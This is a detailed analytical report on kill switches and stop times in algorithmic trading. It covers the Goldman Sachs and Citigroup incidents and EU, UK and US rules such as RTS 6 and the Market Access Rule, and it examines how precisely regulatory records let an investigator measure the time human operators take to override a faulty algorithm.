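Merrill settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Its representative told Fox Business (*Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*) that exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that the firm knew of no client who had suffered harm. These 15 events are of little use for measuring how quickly people react, because nobody has time to use a kill switch when a price collapses and recovers within seconds.

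### Goldman Sachs's lifted blocks

At Goldman Sachs, the automatic controls did trigger, but staff undid them. On 20 August 2013, after Goldman had introduced new software for matching its own options orders with those of clients, a configuration error turned its indications of interest into live orders. These were meant to stay inside Goldman's systems until they found a match. The SEC (2015) found that the firm sent about 16,000 of them to options exchanges in less than an hour, all priced at $1. Goldman's price checks did not block the orders because the limits were much looser before the market opened than during regular hours.

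Goldman also had its own circuit breakers, which automatically shut off outgoing options messages when the message rate passed a set level. An employee in Mission Control, a unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted several of these blocks because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The SEC found that the staff responsible did not fully understand the firm's policies on the circuit breakers.

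The most useful times come from *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a post on the lawyer's blog SEC Actions that summarises the SEC's formal order. Staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the open and for two minutes after it, until about 9:32 a.m. Before the open, Goldman had already stopped creating the orders and begun cancelling those it had sent. Some were still on the exchanges when trading began, and about 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes.

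| Event | Moment | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| First faulty orders | t0 | Before the open, within the hour |
| Goldman halts the orders and starts cancelling | t3 | Before 9:30 |
| Staff lift the last block | A bypass | Until about 9:32 |
| Last faulty orders trade or leave the market | t4 | Minutes after 9:30 or later |

These times are too rough to calculate the override latency to the nearest minute, but the sequence is unusual. Staff gave the command to stop before the market opened, when almost none of the damage had happened. The loss came between t3 and t4, because the cancellations did not finish in time. Most accounts of kill switches describe this interval as short and technical.

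It is also unclear why the staff lifted the blocks. If the circuit breakers blocked every kind of message, they would have blocked cancellations too, and someone might have lifted the blocks to cancel the orders. Neither the SEC's announcement nor the blog's summary settles this. A log would show when each block was triggered and lifted, probably to the second, but not whether the person lifting it was making things worse or trying to fix the problem.

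Under their rules on erroneous trades, the exchanges canceled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, which reduced Goldman's potential loss from $500 million to about $38 million. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC also found a weakness that had not contributed to the incident. Goldman calculated its capital usage only once every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the calculation for months, and had no automatic way to shut off orders when it passed its capital limit. A check every 30 minutes would have run only once or twice during Knight's 45-minute episode.

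### The futures rule that the CFTC withdrew

Rule 15c3-5 applies to securities such as shares and share options, but not to futures contracts, which the CFTC regulates. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have explicitly required US firms that traded futures by algorithm to have a kill switch. The switch would have had to disengage the algorithm immediately, cancel any or all of its resting orders, and prevent new ones. This requirement went further than RTS 6's kill functionality.

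The first version of the CFTC's proposal would also have required trading firms to send exchanges an annual report describing their pre-trade controls and settings. These reports might have exposed limits like Merrill's, since a reader could compare a 5-million-share maximum with a stock's or contract's daily volume. They would not have shown how often the controls triggered. When the CFTC revised the proposal in 2016, it replaced the reports with an annual certificate.

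Much of the opposition concerned other parts of the proposal. Trading firms objected strongly to a provision that would have let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena, and to the registration of firms that the CFTC had not directly supervised before. The 2016 revision softened the source code provision, but the dispute continued.

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and proposed its Electronic Trading Risk Principles in its place, which it adopted that December. The principles require exchanges to apply pre-trade controls to electronic orders and promptly notify CFTC staff of significant disruptions to their platforms. A firm that quickly stops its own faulty algorithm may never cause such a disruption, so the notices are likely to miss the fastest stops, which a benchmark would most need to include.

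### The rule since 2016

The Merrill announcement listed five earlier cases under the Market Access Rule, with penalties ranging from $2.44 million for Wedbush to $12 million for Knight. Merrill's penalty was the largest at the time. Six cases in about five years are weak evidence of how often brokers' controls fail, because the SEC mainly learns of failures that disturb markets or turn up in inspections, and it does not pursue all of them.

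Regulators still supervise brokers under the rule. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which firms use to check their own compliance, has sections on the Market Access Rule and the Consolidated Audit Trail. The section directly after market access covers extended-hours trading. Goldman's experience is relevant to such trading because its $1 orders went out before the open, when its price checks were loosest. A broker that trades overnight has to decide how tight to make those checks when few people are trading and prices can move a long way for ordinary reasons. Tight limits will block more genuine orders, and someone on the night shift will then have to decide whether to lift the limits.

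## The EU and UK kill functionality rule, RTS 6

Unlike the US Market Access Rule, RTS 6 explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. It has applied since 3 January 2018 and sets out the detailed rules under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms and markets. Firms in London and Paris must still comply with Article 12 of RTS 6, which has the same wording in UK and EU law.

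RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch, but none of its 29 articles requires them to log an activation or report one to their regulator. Some articles do require firms to keep data on orders, alerts and software changes, from which an investigator could partly reconstruct an activation.

### Cancelling any or all orders

Article 12(1) requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its resting orders on any or all of the venues it uses. Under Article 12(2), these include orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. Article 12(3) requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent to a venue.

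Without that identification, a firm could only cancel everything, including its good orders. Thomas Joyce had a similar objection to market-level kill switches after Knight's failure. To cancel only a faulty algorithm's orders, the firm needs a label on each order showing its source. The European Commission wrote in the regulation's preamble that a withdrawal is effective only if the firm always knows which algorithms, traders or clients are responsible for an order. Labels might have helped at Knight, where staff watched positions grow in an account and could not quickly tell where they were coming from. The labels would probably have pointed to the router, though not to the one server with the old code.

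Many firms use separate systems for, say, shares, futures and client orders. In July 2017, in answer to a question, ESMA said that such a firm did not need one piece of software with a single button to cancel every order in every asset class, for the firm and its clients. But a single decision still had to be able to withdraw all the orders or any subset.

One decision to stop trading can therefore require pressing several buttons. Suppose a risk manager decides at 10:02:10 to stop all trading and phones three desks, each with its own switch, and the last desk presses its switch at 10:03:00. The firm could record either time as t3, the time of the stop command. If it chooses the earlier one, the interval from t3 to t4 includes 50 seconds of phone calls, which a reader might mistake for slow software. ESMA gave no limit, so it is unclear whether 50 seconds still counts as immediate.

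ESMA also suggested that a firm with a unified system could put a button at its highest level, with "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets. Gradual procedures fit awkwardly with immediate cancellation, but if a firm that supplies many of the prices in a thinly traded bond withdraws them all at once, other traders may find nobody to trade with, and the price may jump. Article 14 likewise requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. Some of the delay in a stop may therefore be deliberate.

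### No time limit, no definition of an emergency, no log

Article 12 does not define "immediately" in seconds. The word also applies only to the firm's ability to cancel, which covers the interval from t3 to t4. No article sets a deadline for deciding to use the switch. The Commission wrote in the preamble that the speed of action after an alert depends on what is reasonable, in efficiency and cost, for the people and systems involved.

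There are decent reasons not to set a time limit for the whole process. The European Commission (2016) described the requirements as applying in a manner appropriate to each firm's business, and cancelling one order on one exchange is much less work than cancelling thousands on 20. A firm also cannot control how quickly an exchange processes its cancellations. But the Commission could have limited the time a firm takes to send them. Without such a limit, a regulator who thinks a firm stopped too slowly has to argue afterwards about what "immediately" means.

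Article 12 doesn't define an emergency either. Under Article 14, each firm sets its own written policy for using the kill functionality, as part of its business continuity arrangements. The firm must train staff on those arrangements, and review and test them every year. One firm could reserve the switch for a complete loss of control, while another uses it whenever a single algorithm malfunctions. If the first reports two activations in a year and the second reports 40, the second may have a more cautious policy.

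RTS 6 is stricter about records of software changes. Article 5 requires a firm to record when it made each material change to its trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a copy of ESMA's briefing with a short summary, lists "kill switch logic" among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. So a firm would normally have to record a programmer's material change to how the kill switch works, but RTS 6 does not require it to record a risk manager's use of the switch.

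RTS 6 requires a firm to send its regulator an incident report only after a material breach of its physical or electronic security. If staff used the kill switch to stop an algorithm that an intruder had taken over, the report would have to describe the measures they took and would presumably mention the switch. A fault like Knight's, which came from an incomplete software installation, would not count as a security breach. Other rules on IT failures or market abuse could require a report about the event that led to a stop, but those reports would describe serious incidents and leave out most of the routine stops that a benchmark needs.

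### Contacts, annual reports and stress tests

Article 2 requires a firm's compliance staff, who check that it follows the rules, to have contact at all times with whoever can trigger the kill functionality, unless they can trigger it themselves. They must also be able to reach the people responsible for each trading system or algorithm. Compliance staff can then stop an algorithm, or have it stopped, when the trader in charge hesitates, though a phone call may lengthen the time between recognising a fault and giving the command.

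Article 16 requires a firm to ensure that its regulator and the trading venues it uses can always reach the staff who monitor its algorithms in real time. The firm must also periodically test its communication channels, including those for contact outside trading hours. Exchange officials reportedly phoned Knight several times while its router kept running, so a working phone line does not guarantee a quick stop. Firms that timed these tests would still learn roughly how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

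Each firm must also assess itself every year under Article 9 and write a validation report. The risk management function drafts the report, the internal audit function (if the firm has one) audits it, and senior management approves it. It covers the firm's algorithms, governance and business continuity arrangements, which include the policy on using the kill functionality. Article 9 does not require a list of the year's kill functionality activations, though a firm could easily add one.

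The annex to RTS 6 lists what firms must consider in this assessment, including the number of algorithms they run and the number of orders they submit and cancel. These figures would help in comparing firms, because three activations in a year mean something different at a firm with five algorithms than at one with 500. None of the criteria concerns how often controls triggered.

A firm also does not have to send the validation report to its regulator routinely, and the reports vary in quality. According to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, the FCA found in its 2025 review of ten firms that self-assessments had improved since 2018, but several still lacked detail, did not cover every part of RTS 6 or did not link their conclusions to evidence.

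As part of the assessment, Article 10 requires a yearly stress test. The firm doubles its highest message and trading volumes from the previous six months and tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can cope. The test must not affect live trading. A firm that timed its cancellations during the test would learn how fast its switch works under load. It would learn less about how its staff would respond in a real incident, because they know a test is happening and don't have to find out what has gone wrong.

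### Pre-trade controls that can slow a stop

Actions triggered by the automatic limits in Article 15 are easier to time than a person's decisions. For example, when the throttle on repeated executions disables a trading system, a designated member of staff must turn it back on, so the firm's log probably records the times of both the stop and the restart. The interval between them measures how long people took to decide that trading was safe again, which differs from override latency but could be worth knowing.

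A firm that wants to submit a blocked order needs approvals, which probably also leave a record, in this case of the block being bypassed. RTS 6 doesn't specify what either record must contain.

One of these controls, the cap on messages under Article 15, could slow the kill switch because it covers cancellations as well as new orders. Suppose a firm has 10,000 resting orders, each needing its own cancellation message, and a cap of 500 messages a second. If the cap applies to the kill switch, withdrawing them all takes 20 seconds, and some may trade in the meantime. The circuit breakers at Goldman Sachs may have caused a similar problem in 2013 if they blocked cancellations along with new orders. A firm can avoid the delay by exempting emergency cancellations from its cap, but Article 15 does not mention such an exemption.

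### A five-second alert at Knight's pace

The only limit in seconds is in Article 16, which requires a firm's monitoring systems to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of "the relevant event". This helps establish t1, the moment when the first signal of a fault becomes available.

Knight's router averaged about 1,480 executions a second. At that rate, it would have made about 7,400 executions in the five seconds before an alert that only just met the limit, trading about 735,000 shares and taking on about $12 million of positions.

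Those five seconds are less than 0.2 percent of the 45 minutes that Knight's router ran. If staff had taken another minute to stop it, the router would have made about 96,000 executions, or 2.4 percent of the actual number. Even that figure probably overstates the early damage, because trading volume was still building in the first few minutes. A firm as slow to respond as Knight would gain far more from deciding faster than from receiving alerts faster.

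The effect of the five-second limit also depends on what the firm treats as the relevant event. RTS 6 doesn't define that event beyond requiring alerts that help staff spot unanticipated trading. An alert set for when Knight's positions passed $500 million would have come after roughly 300,000 executions and still met the five-second limit. One tied to the $2 million limit on its holding account would have come within about six seconds.

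Article 17 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind on busy mornings, and a tool that slow would probably not comply.

### Order records and clocks

Article 28 requires firms that use high-frequency algorithmic trading techniques to record the details of each order immediately after submitting it and to keep the records for five years from that date. The Commission chose this period to match the general one for investment firms' order records. Brokers with slower algorithms may fall outside Article 28, but they must still keep order records under the general rules.

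A record under Article 28 contains the times when the firm decided to deal or received the client's order, when it submitted the order, and when each message passed between the firm and the venue. An investigator could usually establish t0 and t4 from these times. Each event also has a code, and the codes distinguish several ways an order can leave the market.

| What happens | Code |
|---|---|
| A trader cancels an order as part of normal trading | CAME |
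| The firm uses its kill switch | CAME |
| The venue cancels the order | CAMO |
| The venue's staff intervene because the firm has IT problems and needs its orders cancelled urgently | REMH |
| The order reaches the end of its validity period | EXPI |

CAME means that the member, participant or client of the venue cancelled the order on its own initiative, so kill switch cancellations and routine ones are recorded the same way. REMH is the closest to an emergency code, but it also covers other changes that venue staff make to orders. For executed orders, the record identifies the person or algorithm responsible, but it has no field for the person who decided to cancel.

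Article 28 covers only submitted orders, so an order that a firm's own limits block before submission presumably leaves no entry there. The firm may have a record of the block elsewhere.

Brokers that give clients direct electronic access, the EU's term for letting them trade under the broker's own code, must keep more records. Article 21 requires the broker to be able to stop a client's flow of orders. The broker must also record data on the client's orders and cancellations, alerts from its own monitoring systems, and any changes it makes to its filters.

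If the broker stops a client by changing a filter, its records should show the first faulty order, the alert, the stop command and the last cancellation, but not when someone recognised the problem. These records are the closest thing to an activation record in RTS 6. However, they would only show how quickly one firm stops another firm's algorithm, and Article 21 sets no retention period for them.

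Investigators may also be able to use the surveillance systems that firms have for detecting market manipulation. These systems must be able to replay past order and transaction data in fine detail. A replay could show the state of the market when a trader hesitated, but not what the trader saw.

An investigator needs accurate clocks to compare times from different firms and venues. The EU sets rules for business clocks in a separate regulation, known as RTS 25, and RTS 6 refers to it for the number of decimal places in order timestamps. Timestamps under RTS 6 are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and have room for six decimal places, or a millionth of a second. This precision matters for measuring the interval between a firm's stop command and an exchange's confirmation, which may last only milliseconds and requires two clocks that agree. It makes almost no difference when measuring how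 long a person takes to notice a fault.

These timestamps are for order events. RTS 6 sets no time format for a risk manager's note that she used the kill switch. If she wrote "about 10 a.m." in an e-mail, an investigator would know the time of the cancellations to within a fraction of a second, but the time of her decision only to within several minutes.

### What a regulator can demand

RTS 6 does not require firms to report kill functionality activations routinely, so a regulator has to ask for this information. Article 17(2) of MiFID II allows this. A firm must notify its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator may then require a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, main controls and system tests "on a regular or ad-hoc basis". It may also request further information about the firm's algorithmic trading at any time.

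Descriptions of controls and tests would show that a firm has a kill switch and how it tests it. A list of activations would probably count as "further information". The wording appears to let a regulator request such a list from every firm each year, but firms can provide only the records they have kept.

Article 17(2) also requires firms to keep records that are sufficient for the regulator to monitor compliance, and a regulator might argue that these must cover kill switch activations. Firms must have effective controls, and it is hard to judge whether a kill switch is effective without knowing when people used it and what happened next. A firm could reply that test results and order records are enough. The text does not settle the point. The regulator's argument seems strongest after a serious incident, when the activation is the best evidence of whether the switch works, and weakest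 for small stops that a firm may regard as routine.

Article 17(5) goes a little further for brokers that provide direct electronic access, letting the regulator require evidence that they have applied their controls as well as a description of them. A record of blocked orders would be an obvious form of evidence.

In the UK version, the FCA's *MAR 7A.3 Requirements for algorithmic trading* (2018) adds a deadline, giving a firm 14 days from receiving a request to supply details of its strategies, limits and tests, along with evidence that its controls meet the requirements. High-frequency firms must also supply their order records. Two weeks is probably long enough to extract kill switch activations from a well-organised log, but not to reconstruct a year's worth from e-mails and order data.

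In the EU, requests go through the regulator in the firm's home country, which must share the answers with a foreign trading venue's regulator on request. Anyone trying to count activations across the EU would therefore have to collect data from each national regulator, and they might have asked their firms different questions.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Article 12 has not changed in the UK. The FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), its current text of the relevant chapter, dates the article to 1 January 2021, when the UK's own version began. The one recent amendment in that chapter, effective 23 October 2025, replaced references to EU law in Article 9 with UK equivalents without changing the substance of the annual assessment. The UK government's legislation website still showed the old wording of Article 9 in June 2026, so the FCA's copy is the better one to use.

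More changes are coming in the UK, although they mostly concern other rules. According to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*, the FCA has proposed removing the short-selling flags from the order records under RTS 6, with comments due by 6 November 2026. New transaction reporting rules take effect on 3 April 2028, when FCA guidance will also replace the ESMA guidelines on order records and clocks that UK firms now use. In another consultation, summarised in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the FCA proposes moving provisions of RTS 7, the rules for trading venues, into its Handbook.

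Europalov's *Verdipapirmarkedsforordningen (MiFIR)* (2025), an entry on a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, describes a draft Commission regulation of 12 June 2025 that would repeal RTS 25 and set new requirements for synchronising business clocks. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls trigger. The briefing is non-binding and did not amend RTS 6, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why.

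The FCA's proposal on short-selling flags shows that a regulator can revise the contents of order records without rewriting the rest of RTS 6. The FCA could add a code for emergency cancellations in the same way. It could then count kill-switch activations at high-frequency firms from records the firms already have to keep, although it would miss any activation that occurred when a firm had no resting orders to cancel.

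## Citigroup's mistaken basket order of May 2022

UK regulators have published an unusually detailed account of how one algorithmic order was stopped, with some events timed to the second. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the US bank's London trading arm, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked more than half of it. An algorithm began selling the rest, and it had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order almost 14 minutes later.

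Two regulators investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on the day of the order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, also covers four years of earlier problems with Citigroup's controls. Both notices use London time.

### A basket 7,600 times too large

That morning, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices. A trader on its Delta 1 desk, which sells clients products that closely follow share prices, planned to offset part of that risk by selling European shares.

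The tool that normally helped the desk work out such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE accepted the size as either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684, which created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries.

One field in PTE should have exposed the mistake, because it multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so PTE used a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

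### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56, PTE opened a warning window containing 711 messages, with 18 visible at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks and 646 soft blocks among them. The trader could click "Cancel all", which would have cancelled the whole basket, or "Override soft warnings", which dismissed every soft block at once and let through any order without a hard block. The trader chose to override without scrolling down.

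The messages filled 40 screens of text. The algorithm started at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on this window and the next one.

One soft block applied to the basket as a whole, with a threshold of $100 million. It triggered, but because the price feed was down, its message showed the basket's value as unavailable. The message was also at the bottom of the list.

The next window asked for final confirmation and showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked "OK". The FCA reasonably criticised the design of the first window, which mixed hard and soft blocks and let traders dismiss messages they hadn't seen. But the second window was short and showed a total more than 3,300 times what the trader intended, so a more readable warning might not have been enough to stop the order.

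Habit may explain some of this. In November 2020, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Delta 1 trader closed a PTE warning about price limits on a $12.5 million basket, and later explained that traders often received it because of market data problems. This time the warning reflected a real error. A software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to Citigroup's own trades, and the firm made a small loss.

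A hard block on a basket's total value works without anyone having to read a warning. Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never introduced it in London. Another hard block rejected orders for more than 95 percent of a share's average daily volume, but only if they went to the market without passing through an algorithm. The FCA found that either block, had it applied, would have stopped the entire basket.

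### The different figures for what was blocked

The FCA's notice contains two figures for the amount that Citigroup's controls blocked before trading began, $248 billion and $255 billion, which apply to different stages.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sends the rest to CitiSmart, the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
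| CitiSmart does not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm starts to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspends orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The "two hard blocks" that stopped $248 billion of orders were PTE's limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order. Adding the seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept gives $255 billion, the figure in the FCA's announcement of the fine. Those orders failed because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so the firm's size limits stopped only the $248 billion.

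Neither regulator explained why there were 65 hard-block messages but only 58 blocked orders. It is more likely that seven of the 58 orders broke both limits and produced two messages each than that the extra messages came from the seven orders CitiSmart did not accept, because CitiSmart received those orders only after the trader had dismissed the window in PTE.

Automatic controls had stopped or suspended about 94 percent of the basket by value by the time the trader cancelled it. One control suspended an order if the share's price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived, and it caught eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that the 5 percent threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

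The algorithm's design also limited the damage. It followed a volume-weighted average price strategy, which spreads an order over the day roughly in line with normal trading, so it had sold less than 1 percent of its $189 billion order when the trader stopped it after 14 minutes.

### Almost fourteen minutes of selling

| London time | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal algorithmic orders hands over to another desk | |
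| 08:54 | The trader enters the order | |
| 08:56 | The warning window opens, and the trader dismisses it | t1, earliest reading |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts, and the first of 284 alerts reaches the monitoring screen | t0, and t1, middle reading |
| 08:56:46 | The last of the 284 alerts arrives | |
| About 08:58 | European share indices start to fall sharply | t1, latest reading |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position | t2 |
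| Between 09:07 and 09:10:30 | The trader first tries to cancel | t3, not published |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order | t4 |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk | |

The algorithm sold for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, from t0 to t4, at an average of about $101 million a minute. Knight's router built its positions about one and a half times as fast. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute.

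Within six seconds of the algorithm's start, the monitoring screen had received an alert for each of the 284 orders, all larger than $25 million, and showed that they came from a single desk and trader. But the people who usually watched that screen were on leave, and their team had had a vacancy for a year. The desk covering for them mainly handled external clients' orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions on internal desks. While the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. A senior manager told them that Citigroup was responsible after the trader had cancelled the basket.

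Another team independently monitored all the firm's electronic trading for signs of disorderly markets. Its system had filtered out all but eight of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the order went out, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the problem by chance at 09:07, while using a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a position that would gain $1.075 billion if share prices doubled, but saw an $800 million position in the opposite direction that was growing fast. The first signal had gone unrecognised for between ten and eleven and a half minutes, depending on when in that minute the trader looked. That interval is weak evidence of how quickly people respond to alerts, because nobody responded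 to one. If the trader had checked at 09:20 instead, the stop would probably have come about 13 minutes later.

Cancelling took a further two and a half to three and a half minutes and "several attempts". Neither regulator explained why the earlier attempts failed. The delay belongs between t3 and t4 if the software caused a failure, but between t2 and t3 if the trader was still looking for the right order.

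These last minutes may have been the most expensive. If the $800 million position consisted of shares sold by mistake, the algorithm sold the remaining $600 million at $170 million a minute or more. The position cannot have fully included the client's trade, because the algorithm would have had to sell nearly $1.9 billion by 09:07, more than it sold in total. But other trades may have contributed to the position, so this rate is only a guess.

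### The fall in European shares

Prices had already slipped a little that morning, and within five minutes of the algorithm's start the MSCI Europe ex UK index was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The pan-European STOXX 600 index, already down, fell by more than two further percentage points in about two minutes from 08:58, the Cyprus Mail (2022) reported the same day. Stockholm's main index dropped as much as 8 percent but was down only 1.2 percent by 10:42. Belgium's fell more than 5 percent and France's 3 percent, according to Fortune (2022).

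Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* estimates that selling $1.4 billion of shares briefly removed about $315 billion from the value of European companies. Trading was thin because London was closed. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was the other algorithms and "stops" that the fall set off. Stops are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level, so a sharp fall can lead to more selling.

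Most of the fall was over in about five minutes, but the algorithm kept selling for roughly another nine, so an outsider who used the recovery in prices to date the stop would have placed it too early. A faster human response would have greatly reduced Citigroup's loss, but indices would probably still have fallen sharply. If a monitor had phoned the trader at 08:58 and the trader had again needed three and a half minutes to cancel, the selling would have ended at about 09:01:30, with perhaps $490 million sold at the average rate. The trades stood because Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel them, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022).

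### A bypass and an override by the same person

The trader bypassed the soft blocks at 08:56 and overrode the algorithm at 09:10:30. If a log recorded both simply as human intervention, the firm would seem to have been vigilant twice, although the first intervention released the orders that the second had to stop. The counts also depend on whether the log counts clicks or messages. There was one dismissal of soft blocks and one successful cancellation by clicks, but there were 646 dismissals by messages.

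The best available response was "Cancel all" in the first window, but it might not have counted as an override, since no algorithm had started. A search for uses of the kill switch could also miss the cancellation that actually stopped the order, because neither regulator described it as a use of Citigroup's kill functionality. The trader appears to have cancelled the order in PTE, as he or she might on any other day.

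The record of Citigroup's error is still much better than Knight's, because the UK regulators reported the minute when the trader recognised the problem and described what the trader was looking at. At least three quarters of Citigroup's delay came before that minute, whereas most of Knight's probably came after its staff knew something was wrong. Better alerts would have helped Citigroup most, while Knight needed someone with clear authority to disconnect the router.

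This is partly because the faults were of different kinds. Knight's staff had to find out where their software had malfunctioned, whereas Citigroup's algorithm correctly carried out a mistaken instruction. The trader who noticed the mistake knew what the instruction should have been, and had little left to diagnose after looking at PTE again.

In July 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority ordered Citigroup to have an independent expert analyse the incident and the firm's controls. The regulator published its findings almost two years later. It complained that Citigroup had sometimes produced incomplete documents.

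### Earlier incidents and unread records

The Prudential Regulation Authority also recorded the timing of an earlier stop that was closer to what people usually mean by a kill switch. In May 2021 a client's order caused Citigroup's order router to send child orders to an exchange at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity at 14:27 and told Citigroup. An IT support team sought approval from the desk that handled electronic orders, then manually cancelled the parent order, which ended the flow by 14:45.

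The router had sent 1,066,493 child orders by the time it was stopped. At 600 a second that takes just under 30 minutes, which suggests that the fault began at about 14:15. Citigroup stopped the router 18 minutes after the first known signal, which came from outside the firm. Its own monitors did not detect the fault because a software bug had disabled the duplicate-order control four months earlier. The regulator did not break down the 18 minutes, so it is unclear how long the IT team waited for permission.

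In May 2018, an alert at Citigroup failed in a different way. The bank was to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two trades cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split that order in two and got an order for two million shares into the closing auction, but they did not see the alert for the sale until the auction had ended. Their monitoring system did not link the two orders or put the largest alerts first. Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

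Citigroup's internal auditors had found weaknesses in the kinds of records that a benchmark would need. In June 2018 they warned that problems in electronic trading could prevent the firm from effectively monitoring when staff activated kill switches and when trading resumed. In August 2020 they reported that managers of the share-trading business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were not monitoring traders' dismissals of soft blocks, including those in PTE. The firm may therefore have had the data without anyone using it to check whether traders dismissed too many warnings.

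### Fines in London and Germany

On 22 May 2024, the FCA announced that it had fined Citigroup £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority announced a fine of £33,880,000. Both fines included a 30 percent discount for settling. Each regulator started from a share of the Delta 1 business's revenue, then adjusted for factors including the firm's earlier penalties and its repairs to its controls. Neither used a formula based on how many minutes the stop took. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

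Two days later, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined the bank's Frankfurt-based sister company €12,975,000, according to its announcement, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The German company had outsourced monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it, according to the BaFin statement reprinted in Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024). That statement attributes the input error to one of the German company's traders, whereas the UK notices place the trader on the London firm's Delta 1 desk. Zawya linked the German fine to the same $1.4 billion of mistaken sales, so a count of penalties would record this one incident three times.

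## Kill requests at trading venues and published trading halts

In May 2021 an exchange noticed Citigroup's runaway order router before the bank did, and in 2012 exchange staff reportedly phoned Knight several times while its router kept trading. A venue can cancel a firm's resting orders on its own system or cut off the firm's access without waiting for the firm to act. Many venues also run automatic halts that pause trading for everyone. Some venues' procedures for cancelling a firm's orders are public, but the only detailed public counts are of the automatic halts.

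### Who can ask a venue to stop a firm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, contains the detailed EU rules for trading venues, and the UK kept its own version. RTS 6 obliges firms to have a kill switch. *Capacity and resilience of trading venues*, a chapter of the UK text, also requires each venue's conditions for members to include a policy on using kill functionality.

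The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* lists two trading venue powers that are relevant to stopping a firm.

| What the venue must be able to do | When, or at whose request |
|---|---|
| Suspend a member's or trader's access | On its own initiative, or at the request of the member, a clearing member, the clearing house (if its rules allow) or the regulator |
| Cancel a member's unexecuted orders | At the member's request, if a technical problem prevents it from deleting them |
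| | When the order book contains erroneous duplicated orders |
| | After the venue's operator or the regulator has suspended the member |

A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that trades settle, so it has good reason to want a failing member stopped. But the article mentions it only as a party that can request a suspension. If the venue agrees to suspend the member, the third case presumably also lets the venue cancel the member's orders.

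The article requires venues to have these powers but sets no time limit for using them. Venues must publish their policies and keep records of them for at least five years. The article does not require venues to publish their kill functionality activations, or even to keep a list of them.

### BrokerTec's procedure

The US exchange company CME Group owns BrokerTec, a venue for European government bonds and repos (short-term loans secured on bonds). Under CME Group's published *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), BrokerTec can cancel a single order, all of one customer's orders, or every customer's orders in one instrument.

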